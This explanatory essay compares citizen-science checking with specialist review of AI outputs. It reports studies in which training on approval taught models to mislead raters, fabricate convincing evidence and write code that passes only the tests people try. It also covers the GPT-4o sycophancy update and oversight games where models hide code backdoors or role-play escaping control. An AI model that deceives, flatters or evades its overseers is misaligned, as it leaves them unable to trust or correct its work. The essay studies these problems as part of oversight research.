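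In software, a working demonstration does a similar job. A maintainer can run a short program or follow a set of instructions that triggers the bug, instead of reasoning through the code. Stenberg finds that AI-written reports often include good demonstrations, which used to be a hard part of a reporter's work. But the reports also repeat themselves and run to hundreds of lines, which wastes some of the time saved. Stenberg would like reporters to start with a short paragraph in their own words.

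Specialists have saved the least time in medicine. Doctors save time by letting the AI conduct the interview and reviewing it when convenient, but they still have to think through the case. They can quickly catch invented facts by checking the transcript, but they have no comparable way to check the diagnosis, which may take weeks of tests to confirm or may never be confirmed.

Cheaper production can also cancel out faster checking. If a vulnerability report with a demonstration cost $2 to produce instead of $20, the last ratio in the table would rise from 5 to 50, even though each report took the maintainer no longer to check. The same budget would pay for ten times as many reports, and the maintainers would have to read them all.

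Using outside firms doesn't reduce the work of reviewing a finding, but it shifts much of that work from volunteer maintainers to reviewers Anthropic pays. That gives Anthropic a reason to discard doubtful findings early. Someone who can send curl a report for the price of a prompt has much less reason to hold back a doubtful one.

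## What changes when the output comes from a trained system

Doctors, mathematicians and programmers who check AI outputs do much the same job as iNaturalist's identifiers, but checking a model's output differs from identifying a fly in several ways. A company may retrain its model on the checkers' verdicts, and it may be unable to show the output to outsiders. The output may also run to thousands of steps, or be something nobody knows enough to judge.

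### Training on approval

No insect has evolved to fool iNaturalist users, so a feature that separates two species this year will still separate them next year. Training a model on people's approval can favor wrong answers that look right, much as birds favored hoverflies that look like wasps by leaving the best imitators alone. A feature that helps specialists spot a model's wrong answers may therefore stop working after further training.

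Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 70 of them clumsy and 30 polished. Raters approve 20% of the clumsy ones and 90% of the polished ones, so they approve 41 in total. If the company trains the model until its wrong answers resemble the approved ones, about two thirds of its wrong answers will be polished. The same raters, working just as carefully, will then approve 66% of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in an early experiment with real people. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and argue for its choice, using rewards from a separate model that had learned from people's judgements. They trained another to write short programs and rewarded it when a program passed the two simplest tests, because people who check programs tend to try a few simple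 cases. After training, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer with the text in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward learned from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
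| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models hardly any more accurate. The question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the tests people thought of but failed others. The students who checked the programs spent slightly longer on these than on those written before training, so they weren't putting in less effort.

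Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. During training, the software cut each text so short that about 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what was left, and the reward model saw none of the text. The model being trained could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. In the one setting they retested, they used a newer model and let both models see the full text, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human raters, and they accept that training on approval can reward misleading people.

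The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but it may more closely resemble training on rare subjects. If a chatbot knows little about *Thaspium* and is trained on the choices of raters who know nothing about it, the chatbot and its reward model are in much the same position as two models that can't see the text. Using a specialist's judgements would be like giving the reward model the text.

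Later results are consistent with the original. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. It also made the model use more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and literally true but misleading statements.

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks contributed to the problem along with other changes. Users who tried the update before its release liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgement and released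 the update, then began withdrawing it three days later.

### How easily specialists are misled

Those expert testers noticed something that hadn't shown up in users' ratings, which is encouraging for specialist review. Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability, so the best evidence on whether specialists are harder to mislead comes from medicine.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which doctors read mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI's suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also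 defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Deference is therefore a greater risk on rare subjects, where checking is harder.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested 28 doctors on rare blood diseases. Each doctor made a diagnosis, saw a list of ten possibilities from OpenAI's o1 model, and could then revise it. The list helped less experienced doctors but made no significant difference to specialists. When the list left out the right disease, doctors often failed to improve, and some did worse. With only seven doctors at each level of experience, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on specialists.

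Noticing an error is also different from acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI judge's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts spotted 29% of the planted errors when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. But they changed only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, about as often as after seeing a correct AI rating. Rating the videos first may have made them less likely to be swayed by the errors, which supports asking specialists for a verdict before showing them any AI help.

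### Keeping some verdicts out of training

A company can also use some specialists' judgements only for testing. The model then can't learn what convinces those specialists, because their approval never affects its training.

It is easy to lose the separation between testing and training by accident. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, all of which are right 80% of the time, and tests each on 300 answers. Through luck alone, the highest score will be about 84% on average. If the company uses the scores to choose which version to release, the test has become a mild form of training. When some versions are more convincing than others, choosing the highest score can also favour the one that best fools the specialists.

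The company therefore needs a final set of judgements that it doesn't use to choose between versions. Ideally these would come from different people, since a model trained on one specialist's approval may have learned that person's blind spots. This is difficult on rare subjects. In the earlier budget, a panel could check about 650 outputs per field each year, and any reserved for testing can't be used for training. Where a field has only one specialist, it is probably better to use that person for testing than for training, because the company would otherwise have no independent way to tell whether training had worked.

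### Outputs the public can't see

Anyone can recheck an iNaturalist photo, and people do so for years, which is probably why older records are more accurate than recent ones. A company can't post its users' medical questions so that everyone can correct the model's answers, and it shouldn't publish a detailed answer about making a dangerous virus just to find out whether it's right.

A vetted panel is the obvious alternative. Yu and colleagues took 158 real patients' records from their own hospital and removed personal details and stated diagnoses. All 28 doctors who worked on cases from this collection came from the same hospital. A company could do the same with users' conversations, and restrict access more tightly for hazardous subjects.

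Redacting details that identify a person can also remove information a specialist needs. The garter snake's red head is a good clue on the California coast but not in the east. If the software removes the user's location from a question about that snake, the specialist can't tell whether the chatbot's answer was right. Replacing the town with its state or region would often be enough. Specialists also need a way to report that redaction has made an answer impossible to judge, or they will have to guess.

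The bigger loss is open correction. If each knowledgeable visitor to a public record has a 5% chance of noticing a particular mistake, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 visitors will notice it. Two panel members who each have a 70% chance do about as well, at 91%, but the panel usually looks once, while visitors keep coming to the public record. Both figures also assume that people miss mistakes independently, which is less likely for two colleagues than for 50 strangers.

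Some outputs don't need this protection. A company could publish answers to questions that its own staff wrote, or that users agreed to share, and let anyone correct them. curl makes a similar distinction, asking people to report less serious flaws publicly and keeping serious ones private. Public correction would work well for wildflowers, where the answers are mostly harmless and the few people who know the subject may live anywhere. In medicine or virology, most of the outputs worth checking would probably have to stay with the panel.

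### Thousands of steps in several fields

People checking a record on iNaturalist only have to identify the organism. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task by itself over many steps, may search for data, write code, run it and act on the results. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, point out that errors can build up over these steps while people check only occasionally.

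If an agent takes 2,000 steps and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it has a 14% chance of making no mistakes. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, and many of the others do no harm. But somebody has to find the harmful ones, and checking each step for 30 seconds would take nearly 17 hours.

Dividing the checking among specialists helps, much as partial judgements do for a question that crosses several fields, but it can miss mistakes that fall between the fields. Suppose a council asks an agent whether blowflies are declining in its area. The agent downloads records, discards those without a species name, fits a statistical model and writes a report that finds a decline. A *Lucilia* specialist confirms the names, a statistician approves the model and a programmer finds no bugs. But recent records are more likely to be still waiting for a species name, so discarding unnamed records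 could have produced the decline. Each specialist checked their own part correctly, and nobody was assigned to check that step.

### Auditing the people instead of the output

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a different kind of check for AI companies' own research, which they call a comprehension audit. Auditors test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it:

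1. Independent auditors, who have worked inside the company long enough to know its systems, choose an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They choose some of the work at random.
2. They study the code, results and history, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
3. The people responsible explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can't use AI to produce their answers. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes.
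4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the people responsible have fixed the problem. A team that keeps failing can lose its permission to release anything.

Each important aspect needs at least one person who can answer questions about it, but nobody has to explain neural network behavior that the industry itself doesn't understand.

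Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development. In that report, "leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result, though a person can approve a result without understanding it.

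If a share *f* of the work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Bodkin and colleagues use this to work out how many audits a company needs:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

These numbers stay the same however much work the AI produces, which is the proposal's great attraction. But the audits can reveal only a general decline in understanding. If 250 of 1,000 pieces of work would fail, 17 random audits will find about four of them.

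Nobody has tried the proposal yet. People can understand a piece of work and still miss a mistake in it, so audits would complement checks of the output. Auditors also need expert knowledge of the subject, so the shortage of specialists would limit audits too.

Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on how people could keep overseeing AI's work at the volume automated research produces. Citizen science has scaled human checking to well over 100 million records, but people can usually judge each record on its own. Research on flagging and routing is more relevant, though it mostly deals with single answers or cases. Research on overseeing long, connected pieces of work does seem to be missing.

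### Results beyond every specialist

Some specialist usually knows enough to judge what a fly is. Even if the species is new to science, someone who knows its relatives can often tell that it doesn't match any of them. A model, however, may produce a result that no living person knows enough to judge.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight suffers as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games against each other and rated the players with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players:

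chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) ÷ 400))

If the overseer and the opponent have equal Elo scores in a game, the overseer wins half the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about 9% of the time. General ability has a separate Elo score, and an advantage in it can matter more in one game than in another.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points ahead in general ability:

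| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others only because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

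These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Suppose that an overseer would be 400 points ahead in the game against an equally capable model, but has to oversee one that is 400 points more capable. If each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, the chain works like this:

| Steps in the chain | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that every step succeeds |
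|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Smaller steps are safer, but the chain fails if any one of them fails, so adding more eventually makes things worse.

The study measured contests between language models, some of which the researchers had told to deceive or escape. No human specialist took part. The hidden faults were often obvious to people, and more capable models were better at producing a working fault but not at disguising it. The results are therefore a reason to worry about models that deliberately work against their overseers, but much weaker evidence about honest mistakes. General ability is also a poor guide to knowledge of a narrow subject. Someone who has studied *Lucilia* for 20 years may know less than a frontier model about almost everything else and still be able to correct it on those flies.

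Specialists may still be able to test a result that is beyond their expertise. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof. If a model's output includes an unfamiliar feature for telling two species of fly apart, a museum can test that feature on 50 specimens already identified by DNA. If it works on all 50, the rule of three puts its error rate below about 6% for similar flies. The specialist doesn't need to know how the model found the feature. But when a claim can't be tested, such as a diagnosis for a patient who simply got better, a specialist's verdict is only an informed opinion.

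### Which parts carry over

| Part of the citizen-science arrangement | Does it carry over? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers sort unnamed records into broad groups | Software can do it | The company checks how often it sends rare subjects to the wrong field |
| Specialists browse for records they like | Partly | They have permission to see the outputs, and someone is responsible for the dull ones |
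| Filters send doubtful records to an appointed reviewer | Yes | Specialists also see some unflagged outputs on rare subjects |
| People with a good record have more influence | Yes | The company tests them on known answers in their own narrow subject |
| Several people agree on a name | Partly | They judge separately, before seeing an AI's verdict |
| Verifiers can choose "plausible" or "unable to verify" | Yes | The company keeps these answers instead of forcing a yes or no |
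| Experts re-check a random sample | Yes | The company samples within rare subjects and keeps the verdicts out of training |
| Anyone can correct a record years later | Rarely | The output is neither private nor hazardous |
| Each record asks one small question | For single answers | For an agent's work, specialists judge the parts and somebody understands the whole |
| Some specialist knows the answer | Usually | Otherwise, the result comes with a proof, a demonstration or a possible experiment |
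| Enthusiasts work for nothing | Rarely | The company offers pay, credit and some control over how it uses their judgements |
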